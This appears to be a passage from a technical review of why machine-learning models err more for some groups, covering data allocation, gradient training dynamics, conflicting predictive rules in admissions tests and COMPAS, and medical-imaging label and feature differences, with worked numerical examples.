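Rolf and colleagues also used the law to plan data collection. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each genre, then chose the allocation with the lowest predicted error for the worse-served genre. Averaged over ten trials, this allocation gave that genre a lower error than equal or proportional sampling did, without raising population error. But the recommendations varied widely across trials. The recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from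 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000.

Another experiment contradicts the law's assumption that extra data from other groups never hurt. The full ISIC collection combines several studies. One of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of benign lesions. Leaving SONIC out of the training data raised the AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. Rolf and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the fraction of malignant lesions differs between studies.

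### Group as a feature when examples are scarce

Rolf and colleagues compared versions of the Adult and Mooc datasets with and without group information. When a group's share was very small, its error generally rose more in the versions with this information. They attribute this to having few examples from which to learn the group-specific parts.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In the Adult dataset, removing sex and the categories "husband" and "wife" made errors depend more on the total amount of data, as the explanation predicts. In the Mooc dataset, removing the group information had the opposite effect. The Mooc comparison is also a less precise test, because it removed all demographic features together, including country and year of birth.

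Including group information was not generally harmful. In Mooc, the demographic features improved accuracy for students with at most a secondary education, so Rolf and colleagues kept them in their main analysis. In Adult, group information made little difference when the groups were about equal in size. Whether it helps an underrepresented group depends on how much the group's rule differs from everyone else's and how many examples are available for learning that difference.

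### Later work on the law and on allocation

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fitted the same law to models that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the estimates were even less stable. For the groups defined by sex, the estimate of σ was zero for women and 278 for men, with a standard deviation of 647 for men. The estimates also changed a great deal with small changes in which data points they included. A plausible reason, which they give, is that every group in the 2021 experiments improved with more of its own examples, whereas some of the X-ray groups did not, and if the own-example term is zero, any value of p fits equally well.

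They therefore replaced the law with a straight line relating a group's performance to its share. A line can't predict the error at much larger sample sizes, but it can show whether the share matters. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's own examples matter most when a pretrained model represents that group's cases differently from the other group's cases with the same outcome, and their fine-tuning experiments support this. In one experiment, a model classifying digits as even or odd could handle a new ink color without examples of it, but needed examples of the digits themselves.

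The floor is hard to estimate for scaling laws in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared laws fitted to independent sets of 128 training runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. A difference between two groups' fitted floors is therefore weak evidence that a gap would remain with much more data, unless the errors have already begun to level off.

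Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, choose allocations without fitting a scaling law. They divide the data into four cells by outcome and one other attribute, for example the type of bird in a photograph and whether the background is land or water. They treat the features in each cell as normally distributed and calculate the best linear classifier for a given mix of cells. The derivative of its average accuracy over the four cells with respect to the mix indicates which cells to enlarge first. This requires only estimates of how well the features separate the outcomes and the attribute, so it avoids the many training runs that the 2021 method requires.

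Their theoretical classifier is the best one for the training distribution, as if data were unlimited, so the theory describes the effect of each cell's weight but leaves out estimation error. Its results still match the 2021 experiments in that many mixes do about equally well. Across 117,649 mixes, the cell-balanced one reached an average accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. When neural networks were trained on 343 mixes of each of four image and text data sets, many unequal mixes also matched the cell-balanced one, and some beat it.

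## Why gradient training learns the majority first

Even with plenty of examples from every group, a model can do badly for a small group because training stopped too soon. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, until the loss stops falling or the developer ends the run.

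Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, write the loss as the sum of a majority part and a much smaller minority part:

L(θ) = L_A(θ) + L_B(θ)

The training loss, as a function of the model's parameters θ, is the sum of a part from the majority group A and a part from the minority group B, each weighted by the group's share of the data. If B supplies 3% of the examples and the average loss per person is similar in both groups, A's part is about 32 times as large as B's. The gradient is also a sum of two parts, and early in training B's part is often smaller by a similar factor.

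A model with only two parameters is enough to produce a delay. Suppose that a affects predictions only for A, and b only for B. Both start at 0 and have a best value of 1, and the loss is

0.97 · (a − 1)²/2 + 0.03 · (b − 1)²/2

With small steps, a's remaining distance to its target shrinks as e^(−0.97t) and b's as e^(−0.03t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. Parameter a has covered 90% of its distance by t = 2.4, and b by t = 77. Fitting one group does not hinder fitting the other here, so both losses eventually approach zero, and B's falls more slowly only because B's share of the data is small.

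### Solutions with and without the minority

Bachoc and colleagues' first theorem compares the solutions of the full problem with the solutions of a problem that leaves the minority out. A solution here means a point where the gradient is zero. The theorem pairs each full solution with a majority-only solution at a distance of at most

4τ/δ

where τ limits the minority's influence on the gradient and δ measures how sharply the majority's loss curves around its solutions. The theorem requires τ to be small compared with δ, and it rules out flat directions, along which the parameters could move without changing the majority's loss.

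For example, suppose the two groups share a single parameter θ, whose best value is 0 for A and 1 for B:

0.97 · θ²/2 + 0.03 · (θ − 1)²/2

The majority-only solution is 0 and the full solution is 0.03. Between 0 and 1, B's gradient is at most 0.03, and the curvature of A's part is 0.97, so the bound is about 0.12. The full solution must therefore stay close to A's best value, although B's best value is far away.

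The model with parameters a and b does not meet the theorem's conditions, because A's loss does not depend on b. Training on A alone would leave b at 0, a distance of 1 from the full solution. Large networks often have flat directions too, so the theorem alone does not establish that their full and majority-only solutions are close.

Bachoc and colleagues also show that, in most of the parameter space, a step that lowers the full loss lowers the majority's part as well. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two parts and η for the step size. A small step changes the majority's loss by about

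−η · (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B)

This is negative whenever g_A is longer than g_B, whatever their directions. A step can therefore harm the majority only where g_A is at most as long as g_B, which is mostly near the majority's solutions. In the example with a shared parameter, this happens only when the parameter is between 0 and 0.03.

This isn't guaranteed for the minority, group B. If the shared parameter starts at 0.5, every step moves it towards 0.03, and B's loss rises from the first step.

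Their third result is a lower bound on how much longer a model must train to leave the neighborhood of a majority-only solution. Leaving is slow because the majority's gradient is close to zero there, so mainly the minority's small gradient moves the parameters. If the total gradient is never longer than G in that region, moving a distance D takes at least D/G units of training time. In the two-parameter example, a has covered 99% of its distance by t = 4.7, but b has covered only 13% and needs another 72 units to reach 90%.

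### Experiments on images and tables

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay by training ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-2, a two-class collection of small photographs. The minority supplied 3% of the examples. Moving from the majority-only solution to the full solution took about 469 epochs (passes through the training data), even though the two solutions were close together, as in the theorem, and the parameters changed by only about 0.6%.

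The minority in this experiment is one of the two label classes, so a network can fit all the majority's pictures by giving every picture the majority's label, which makes it wrong about the whole minority. A demographic group usually contains both labels, so a model that has learned only from the majority will typically classify some of the group's members correctly, and the delay could be much shorter. In the ten-class CIFAR-10 experiment, the minority is again a label class.

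Bachoc and colleagues trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on the Adult census records. Their minority was women with high incomes. A model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman will be right about most women and wrong about nearly all of this minority. Accuracy within the minority is the true positive rate for women, so a delay in learning this minority would widen the equal opportunity gap more than the accuracy gap between women and men.

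XGBoost builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the minority rose to 0.85 on the training data but stayed near 0.60 on the test data. A shortage of minority examples explains this gap better than slow training does, because further training improved the fit to examples the model had already seen but did little for new ones.

### Earlier evidence of a drop in minority accuracy

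By 1993, researchers had noticed that networks are slow to start learning small classes. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, studied why accuracy on a small class often falls before it rises, an effect they call the "minority initial drop". In one experiment with 60 majority examples for every minority example, accuracy rose to 100% on the majority class and fell to 0% on the minority class within the first epoch.

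They trace the drop to the lengths and directions of the gradients. If the majority's gradient is C times as long as the minority's, and α is the angle between them, a small step lowers the minority's loss only when

1 + C · cos(α) > 0

When the two gradients are equally long, the condition fails only if they point in exactly opposite directions. When the majority's gradient is 60 times as long as the minority's, the condition fails once the angle between them exceeds about 91 degrees, so even a slight disagreement makes the minority's loss rise.

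To test this explanation, Francazi and colleagues rescaled the two gradients to the same length at every step, and the drop disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the rescaled version had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Rescaling was not enough when each step used a small random batch, as is usual in practice, because a batch contains few minority examples and their average gradient often points in the wrong direction. Putting equal numbers of both classes in every batch prevented the drop.

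The ratio of the gradients matters more here than the ratio of the class sizes. The two ratios are similar at the start of training, but they diverge as the model fits the majority class and that class's gradient shrinks. A class can also have a small gradient for other reasons, such as how difficult it is to learn.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. Its network learned four classes of handwritten digits, two of them ten times as common as the other two. The loss on the rare classes rose at first, and accuracy on them began to improve only after 100 steps. Giving the rare classes more weight in the loss made the network learn all four at more similar rates.

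### Why the larger group does not always come first

Group share is only one influence on the order of learning. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a linear classifier that learns from two groups, each with its own linear rule. The classifier gets a new example at every step, so it never runs short of data. When the groups' features have the same average and the two rules are similar, the group whose features vary more is learned faster at first, because larger feature values produce larger gradients. Group share becomes important later. With small steps, the classifier ends up closer to the rule of the group with the larger product of share and feature standard deviation.

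One group can therefore do better early in training and the other at the end. Jain and colleagues produced this reversal in a classifier trained to detect whether handwritten digits were rotated. One group supplied 10% of the data, but its pixel values varied five times as much as the other group's. The network did better on the small group at first and on the large group later. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, changing each group's share of the data made almost no difference until late in training.

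The order also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked this out for a linear model in which each class has its own typical feature pattern. Ordinary gradient descent learns a class's pattern at a rate proportional to

μ² · p + σ²

where μ is the strength of the pattern, p is the class's share and σ² is the variance of the noise in the features. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.125, it learns a class with a 50% share about twice as fast as one with a 20% share. If the noise is large, σ² dominates the formula and the classes progress at similar speeds.

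Muon is a newer optimizer that rescales each step so that its main directions all have the same size. In the linear model, an idealized version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate until each is fully learned. It reaches the same solution as gradient descent, so the choice of optimizer affects the gap between groups only during training.

Neural networks gave similar results early in training. Vasudeva and colleagues trained one on colored digits, 99% of which had the usual color for their label. All the optimizers were nearly perfect on digits with the usual color. The optimizer Muon was better than the others on digits with an unusual color, especially early on. Its advantage over Adam, a widely used optimizer, was less consistent. Adam did better than Muon for the worst-served group in a task with sentence pairs, and about equally well on photographs of celebrities after longer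 training. Bachoc and colleagues checked their own results with AdamW, a variant of Adam, as well as plain gradient descent.

### Whether longer training closes the gap

The delay disappears if both groups have the same best solution, because fitting the majority then also fits the minority. In the shared-parameter example, if both best values are 0, the total loss is θ²/2 and both groups improve at the same speed, whatever their shares. Two of Bachoc and colleagues' results for linear models therefore assume that the groups' best solutions differ.

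Longer training may or may not reduce the gap between the groups. In the model with parameters a and b, it closes the gap completely. Stopping early leaves B with an avoidable loss, and a penalty on large parameters can have a similar effect. In the shared-parameter model, training ends with the parameter at 0.03, where the loss per person is 0.47 for B and 0.0005 for A. More steps don't change this, because the remaining gap comes from the conflict between the groups.

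A large neural network can also stop improving for a group even though a rule that suits everyone exists. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this by training networks of increasing size to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The groups were the four combinations of hair color and gender, and blond men were the smallest group. They gave all four groups equal total weight in the loss.

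The smallest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst-served group. The largest networks made no errors on the training data and had a lower average error, but their test error on the worst-served group was above 60%. Results were similar for photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird. The lowest error for the worst-served group was 26.6% with a small model and 42.4% with models large enough to fit all the training data.

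Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn solutions that require less memorizing. A model can use gender or background as a shortcut for the majority and memorize the few training examples that do not fit. Using the hair or the bird itself may require memorizing more examples if those features are noisier. In their simulations, making the model larger harmed the worst-served group only when the groups differed in size and the shortcut carried information. Giving small groups extra weight has little effect on a model that already fits every training example. In the linear case they analyzed, training produces the same classifier with or without the weights.

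These findings do not mean that large models are generally worse for small groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the extra weights, the worst-served group had high error at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on the birds. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that in this ordinary training, larger models generally did no harm and larger pretrained models often helped.

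More recent work on CelebA suggests that a better rule can be available to a network that has stopped improving. In *FairDropout* (2025), accuracy on the worst-served group leveled off at about 45% under ordinary training. *FairDropout* confines memorization to certain neurons during training and then switches them off. Switching them off raised accuracy to about 80%, from about 45% with them on. Noise and conflicting rules therefore cannot account for most of the errors under ordinary training, since the network could avoid them without new data.

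## How conflicting rules create gaps in balanced data

Longer training and more examples cannot remove errors that arise because two groups follow different predictive rules. Psychologists studying admissions tests described this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, defined a test as biased for members of a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for them. Her definition is easy to apply to classifiers. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) note in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that test questions correspond to a model's features, and that scoring a test usually amounts to applying a simple linear model.

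### One line for two groups

Suppose a college predicts first-year grades, on a four-point scale, from a test score x. The score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. On average, students with score x earn

Group A: 3.0 + 0.3x

Group B: 2.8 + 0.3x

If the groups are equal in size, the best pooled line is 2.9 + 0.3x, which under-predicts A's grades and over-predicts B's by 0.1 each. If only 10% of the students are in B, the pooled line moves up to 2.98 + 0.3x, and the errors become 0.02 for A and 0.18 for B.

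When the groups are the same size, the pooled line adds the same amount to each group's squared error, but the errors are in opposite directions, which matters for admissions. If the college admits everyone with a predicted grade of at least 3.0, students exactly at the cut-off earn 3.1 on average if they belong to A and 2.9 if they belong to B.

The slopes can differ as well:

Group A: 2.9 + 0.4x

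Group B: 2.9 + 0.2x

With equal groups, the pooled line is again 2.9 + 0.3x. Its average error is now zero in both groups, but it over-predicts by 0.1 for a member of B who scores one standard deviation above average and under-predicts by 0.1 for one who scores one standard deviation below. For A, the errors are reversed. Comparing average errors would therefore miss this conflict.

### Evidence from admissions and employment tests

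Cleary compared Black and white students at three colleges. At two of them she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines, and at the third the common line over-predicted Black students' grades. Temp (1971), in a report also called *Test Bias*, studied 13 institutions and concluded that many of them could not use one equation for both groups. An equation suited to white students generally matched or over-predicted Black students' actual performance.

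Later studies are much larger. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) covers 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The researchers used the same equation for all groups to predict first-year grades from SAT scores and high school grades. They also calculated how strongly these predictors correlated with college grades within each group.

| Group | Average error (actual minus predicted grade) | Correlation within the group |
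|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.09 | 0.63 |
| Men | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| White | +0.03 | 0.62 |
| Asian | +0.03 | 0.61 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| Black or African American | −0.10 | 0.52 |

The average errors are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation for every group except one, which had only 319 students. The correlations differ more between groups. The same information predicts college grades less well for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, which could be due to flatter regression lines, more noise or both.

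Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, checked directly for different slopes. For each entering class in an earlier College Board data set, they compared a single line for everyone, lines with separate intercepts, and lines with separate intercepts and slopes. They scored each option on how closely it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Separate intercepts and slopes scored best in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latinx and white students. Most older studies had found differences only in the intercepts, but a 2010 simulation study had shown that the usual statistical test tends to miss differences in slope. The new result is good evidence that the lines differ, although the scores don't measure how much the differences matter in practice.

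Whether two groups' rules differ also depends on the features. In *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz (2024) studied graduates of New York City's public high schools who attended the City University of New York. After accounting for high school characteristics, they found no difference in prediction by race or ethnicity among students from the same school. Over-prediction was associated with the proportion of Black and Hispanic students at a school.

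The evidence on employment tests is less settled. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, found that cognitive ability tests typically over-predict African Americans' job performance. For Hispanic workers, researchers disagree even about the direction of the error. A 2020 analysis estimated that the tests under-predict their performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2021), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, instead used 119 studies that each reported all the quantities needed for the calculation, and found over-prediction of 0.04 to 0.20.

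### An experiment with equal sizes and equal base rates

Real groups of students differ in size and in average grades, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of conflicting rules. Haider, Clifton and Zhou (2022), in *Unfair AI*, did this with simulated college applicants. Their two groups are equal in size, have the same base rate of success, and have only correct labels. Test scores predict success in group A, which they call privileged, and school grades predict it in group B. The classifier does not receive group membership. The averages of the two features are:

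| | Test score, successful | Test score, unsuccessful | Grades, successful | Grades, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Group B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The rules conflict because the same applicant can have different likely outcomes in the two groups. For example, an applicant with a test score of 12 and grades of 2 will probably succeed if they belong to A and fail if they belong to B. All the features are normally distributed. Test scores have a standard deviation of 2. Grades also have a standard deviation of 2 in the first condition, which makes the two features equally informative, but 5 in the second, which makes success harder to predict in B.

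Haider and colleagues' main classifier is naive Bayes. It calculates the average and variance of each feature among all successful applicants and among all unsuccessful ones, and treats the features as independent evidence. Half of the successful applicants come from A, with an average test score of 13, and half from B, with an average of 8, so their pooled average is 10.5. The pooled average for unsuccessful applicants is 5.5. Mixing the groups halves the difference in average test scores from 10 points to 5, and also halves the difference in average grades.

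Mixing also increases the variances. The pooled variance of test scores is 4 from within the groups plus 6.25 from the difference between them, or 10.25. For the noisier grades it is 25 + 6.25 = 31.25. Naive Bayes gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its averages divided by its variance, which is 0.49 for test scores and 0.16 for grades. The log-odds of success are then

0.49 · (test score − 8) + 0.16 · (grades − 5) + log(base rate / (1 − base rate))

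A typical successful member of A has a test score of 13 and grades of 5, which add 2.4 to the total. A typical successful member of B has a test score of 8 and grades of 10, which add only 0.8. When the base rate is 25%, the last term is −1.1, so the totals are 1.3 and −0.3, and the classifier accepts the applicant from A but wrongly rejects the one from B. When the base rate is 75%, the last term is +1.1. A typical unsuccessful member of A then gets −2.4 + 1.1 = −1.3 and is correctly rejected, but one from B gets −0.8 + 1.1 = 0.3 and is wrongly accepted.

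In the first condition both features have a weight of 0.49, so none of this happens. The next table shows the results, with accuracies calculated from the reported selection and false positive rates. Each cell gives A's figure and then B's.

| Grades in B | Base rate | Selection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As informative as test scores | 25% | 20.7% / 21.0% | 0.4% / 0.5% | 95.1% / 95.3% |
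| | 50% | 50.1% / 49.8% | 4.2% / 3.7% | 95.9% / 96.1% |
| | 75% | 78.6% / 78.8% | 15.8% / 16.7% | 95.7% / 95.5% |
| Noisier | 25% | 21.1% / 15.4% | 0.3% / 7.2% | 95.7% / 79.6% |
| | 50% | 49.9% / 49.4% | 3.0% / 25.9% | 96.9% / 73.5% |
| | 75% | 78.3% / 85.6% | 13.6% / 61.3% | 96.5% / 80.0% |

In the noisier condition with a 50% base rate, the classifier accepts about 97% of the successful applicants in A but only 73% of those in B. This gap doesn't show up in the selection rates, which are almost equal because B's extra false positives happen to make up the difference.

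### Why conflict needs an asymmetry

In the first condition, each group's own best classifier is right more than 99% of the time. A shared classifier is about four percentage points less accurate for each group, so the conflicting rules reduce accuracy without creating a gap between groups.

The reason is that swapping the two groups and also the two features (measured from their averages) leaves the data unchanged. Because of this symmetry, a learning method that treats both features the same way has the same expected error in both groups. A systematic gap appears only if something breaks the symmetry, as the noisier feature in B does in the second condition. In the earlier example with one binary feature, A's outcomes were likewise more predictable than B's. Ma and colleagues analyze two other asymmetries, unequal group sizes and unequal base rates. *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022) describes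 a mathematical model in which the similarity of the groups' rules can also be adjusted.

Even when the data are symmetric, a trained classifier can still be more accurate for one group than the other. A decision tree with only one split can use test scores or grades but not both, so it works well for only one group, like the single-threshold rules in the earlier example.

### How much of the gap comes from noise

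Naive Bayes is not the best pooled classifier for these data, although Haider and colleagues describe their result as a property of Bayes-optimal classifiers. It doesn't use the test score to infer which group an applicant belongs to. A score of 8 is two and a half standard deviations from both of A's averages, so an applicant with this score probably belongs to B, and the classifier should give grades more weight. It should give them little weight when the score is 13 or 3.

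We can separate the effects by calculating the best possible rules from the experiment's distributions. The table covers the condition with noisier grades, and each cell again lists A's figure and then B's.

| | Separate classifiers | Best pooled classifier | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 25% base rate | 99% / 87% | 95% / 84% | 96% / 80% |
| Selection rate, 25% base rate | 25% / 21% | 23% / 21% | 21% / 15% |
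| False positive rate, 75% base rate | 1% / 33% | 13% / 40% | 14% / 61% |

Most of the accuracy gap is due to noise, because it is already there when each group has its own classifier. Sharing the best pooled classifier lowers accuracy by about four points for both groups and leaves the gap almost unchanged. Using naive Bayes lowers B's accuracy by about four more points and accounts for most of the difference in selection rates. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about conflict than it first appears, because much of the additional gap comes from a model class that cannot make good use of the features.

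Haider and colleagues' results for other classifiers fit this explanation. At a 25% base rate, a decision tree with up to five levels of splits selected 21.7% of each group. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, selected 21.7% of A and 19.4% of B. The gap in false positive rates was more persistent. At a 75% base rate, the two groups' false positive rates were 16.4% and 49.0% with the tree, and 14.2% and 45.6% with the support vector machine.

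Haider and colleagues also tried two methods designed to make selection rates more equal. One, Prejudice Remover, selected 75.6% of A and 75.8% of B at a 75% base rate, but its false positive rates were still 2.8% and 30.2%. These are close to the rates for separate classifiers, which suggests that it used group membership. The other method, which trains a classifier under fairness constraints, had false positive rates of 11.9% and 43.2%. In experiments with more features, they found smaller gaps in accuracy and selection rate, but the gap in false positive rates remained.

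Separate classifiers select 21% of group B and 25% of the other group, even though both have a base rate of 25%. This is because B has more applicants with unclear prospects, and when success is uncommon, the best prediction for them is "no". *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst et al., 2022) shows that giving a model group membership as a feature removes the incentive to introduce differences that are absent from the labels, provided that the loss is well behaved. Squared error, for example, encourages predicted probabilities that average 25% in both groups, but turning those probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can bring a difference back.

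### When places are scarce or plentiful

A college with a fixed number of places has to rank its applicants. Haider and colleagues ranked applicants by their naive Bayes probabilities and accepted either the top 10% or the top 90%.

When there were places for 10% of applicants and the base rate was 25%, the classifier accepted 14.9% of A and 5.1% of B. When the base rate was 75%, it accepted 18.1% of A and 1.9% of B, even though B had many more qualified applicants than at the lower base rate. The classifier gives more weight to A's main feature, which makes its predicted probabilities for A more extreme, so most of the top-ranked applicants are from A.

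Members of A also make up most of the bottom of the ranking. With places for 90% of applicants and a base rate of 25%, the classifier accepted 81.3% of A and 98.7% of B, including 98.3% of the members of B who would not succeed. Haider and colleagues compare this to colleges that admit unprepared students who then drop out with debts. Whether a high acceptance rate helps or harms a group depends on what happens to people who are wrongly accepted.

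Separate classifiers would not solve the problem when places are scarce. At a 25% base rate, with places for only the top 10%, A has more applicants who are almost certain to succeed than there are places. B's grades rarely predict success with the same confidence, so ranking applicants by accurate probabilities would give nearly every place to A.

### The rebalanced COMPAS data

Haider and colleagues also used COMPAS, a data set of US criminal defendants from which models predict reoffending. Not reoffending counts as the positive outcome, and its base rate is 14 points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. They added synthetic examples to one group or the other to make the base rates equal, then resampled the data to set the shared base rate at 25%, 50% or 75%.

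| Group with synthetic examples | Base rate | Selection rate, white | Selection rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| White | 50% | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| White | 75% | 89.0% | 81.9% |
| Black | 25% | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| Black | 50% | 75.2% | 51.1% |
| Black | 75% | 91.7% | 78.3% |

These results do not fit the theory well. At a 50% base rate, the theory predicts equal selection rates, but the gaps are over 20 points. At 75%, it predicts a higher rate for the group with noisier features. White defendants have the higher rate in all six rows. The two groups' own best classifiers also differ in accuracy by less than four points, and hardly differ at a 50% base rate. Haider and colleagues say that the Black selection rate rises with the base rate, as predicted, but so does the white one.

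The balancing itself is a more likely cause. Adding cases with one outcome changes a group's predictive rule, as in the earlier example of the thieves. If extra negative cases with typical features lower a group's base rate from 60% to 46%, someone who had a 50% chance of a positive outcome now has a 36% chance. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) derives the same kind of shift for a method that equalizes base rates by weighting examples. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, this method shifts each group's log-odds by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's base rate.

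Suppose white and Black defendants with the same record were originally equally likely to reoffend. After balancing, the white defendants in the data reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same record. A pooled classifier that isn't given group membership cannot adjust for this and will still select more white defendants if their records look more favorable on average. This would produce a gap in the observed direction even if the features were equally informative in both groups.

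Haider and colleagues offer separate evidence that they are not. They trained models on the original data, using one feature at a time, and every feature gave higher accuracy for white defendants. The largest difference was 11.2 points, for the number of juvenile felonies. But these figures partly reflect the unequal base rates. Age category and charge degree both gave an accuracy of exactly 60.91% for white defendants, probably because both models predicted "will not reoffend" for all of them. If so, the same kind of blanket guess would be right for about 53% of Black defendants. The number of prior offenses gave an accuracy of 64.9% for white defendants and 60.4% for Black defendants, so it would improve on guessing by about four points and seven points, respectively.

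## Why the same features can predict differently in different groups

In the COMPAS experiment, the researchers' rebalancing probably changed the groups' predictive rules. Such differences can also enter a data set much earlier. A disease may look different in two groups, a device may give wrong readings for one of them, or doctors may record one group's illnesses less often. These causes can produce identical data but require opposite predictions.

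### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify the causes for medical images. They separate a patient's true condition, Z, from the recorded label, Y. The condition produces visible signs in the image, X, and the label is an imperfect record of the condition. Group membership, A, can then matter in three places:

- In a prevalence difference, the condition is more common in one group, so P(Z | A) differs.
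- In a presentation difference, the same condition produces different features, so P(X | Z, A) differs.
- In an annotation difference, people with the same condition receive different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) differs.

Bayes' rule connects prevalence and presentation to the predictive rule. For a member of group a with features x, the odds of having the condition are

[P(Z=1 | a) / P(Z=0 | a)] · [f(x | Z=1, a) / f(x | Z=0, a)]

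where f is how common the features are among people with or without the condition. If labels miss a fraction m of the group's true cases and contain no false positives, the probability of a positive label is the probability of the condition times 1 − m.

Suppose half of group A has a disease, and a sign of it appears on the scans of 80% of the people who are ill and 20% of those who are healthy. The table gives the probability of a positive label in group B if B differs from A in only one respect.

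| How B differs from A | With the sign | Without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 80% | 20% |
| Prevalence: 10% of B is ill | 31% | 3% |
| Presentation: the sign appears in 40% of the ill | 67% | 43% |
| Annotation: labels miss half of the ill | 40% | 10% |

Among people with the sign, the differences in prevalence and annotation make the best yes-or-no prediction differ between groups. The difference in presentation changes the probabilities but is too small to change the best prediction.

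A difference in prevalence multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every x. This has no effect where the features determine the diagnosis, so one rule can work for both groups there. The effect of prevalence also depends on the disease causing the features. Among the thieves, being a professional presumably influenced reoffending, rather than the reverse, so the groups shared a rule despite their different base rates.

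### Identical data with different causes

The last row of the table has another possible explanation. Among 1,000 members of B, 500 have the sign, and 200 of these have a positive label. Of the 500 without the sign, 50 have a positive label. Missed diagnoses would produce these numbers. Correct labels would produce them too, if only a quarter of the group were ill and the sign appeared in 80% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. Someone in B with the sign has an 80% chance of being ill if diagnoses were missed, but a 40% chance if the labels are correct. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

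Jones and colleagues illustrate the problem with pairs of medical examples. Older people really are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use signs of age in a brain scan. But a collection of skin images may show different disease rates by race only because some patients lack access to a dermatology clinic. Similarly, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, whereas the scans in the earlier ultrasound example differ only because clinics refer patients at different times.

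A single rule for detecting breast cancer from the same visible signs may not suit both sexes, even with perfect labels and equipment. The disease may also be less visible in one sex than in the other, so an accuracy gap could remain even if each sex had its own best rule.

The cause also affects which remedies work. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, created each kind of difference artificially in medical images. For half of the diseased patients in one group, they either blurred the images, removed the patients from the data or relabelled them as healthy. They compared ordinary training with a method designed to remove group information from what the model learns. On unaltered test images, the method helped the affected group only when the training images had been blurred and group membership was easy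 to tell from the images.

### Unmeasured variables and noisy features

Two groups can also have different rules because the data leave out a variable that helps predict the outcome. Suppose that, among people with features x, those with an unmeasured advantage have an 80% chance of success and those without it have a 20% chance, whatever their group. If 90% of these people in A have the advantage but only 10% in B do, their chances of success are 74% in A and 26% in B. Adding the missing variable would remove this conflict between the rules. The New York City students in Mbekeani and Koretz's study may be a real example, since the differences in prediction by race disappeared among students from the same high school.

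Measuring a feature inaccurately has a similar effect. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that random measurement error can create a gap in loss between groups even when the error is equally large for everyone, outcomes are recorded correctly and data are unlimited.

In their main example, the outcome equals the true value of a single feature. Two thirds of people belong to group A, where the true value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The rest belong to B, where the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. The measured value x adds a random error with a variance of 1. The best pooled line is

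predicted outcome = 0.55 + 0.73x

The slope is less than 1 because some of the variation in x is measurement error. The line therefore pulls predictions towards the overall mean of 2, and on average it over-predicts by 0.27 for A and under-predicts by 0.55 for B. The difference between these average errors is

[variance of error / (variance of true values + variance of error)] · (difference in group means)

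which is 3/11 · 3, or 0.82. The squared error is 0.64 for A and 0.90 for B.

The true value predicts the outcome in the same way in both groups, but the measured value does not. Among people with a measured value of 2.5, the average outcome is 1.5 in A and 3.25 in B. This measurement is probably too high for a member of A and too low for a member of B.

Adding group as a feature brings the average error to zero in both groups and lowers the squared errors to 0.34 and 0.52. The squared errors still differ because true values vary more in B. But two people from different groups with the same true value now get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average. If the groups later become alike, the model's predictions will still differ by group until new data outweigh the old.

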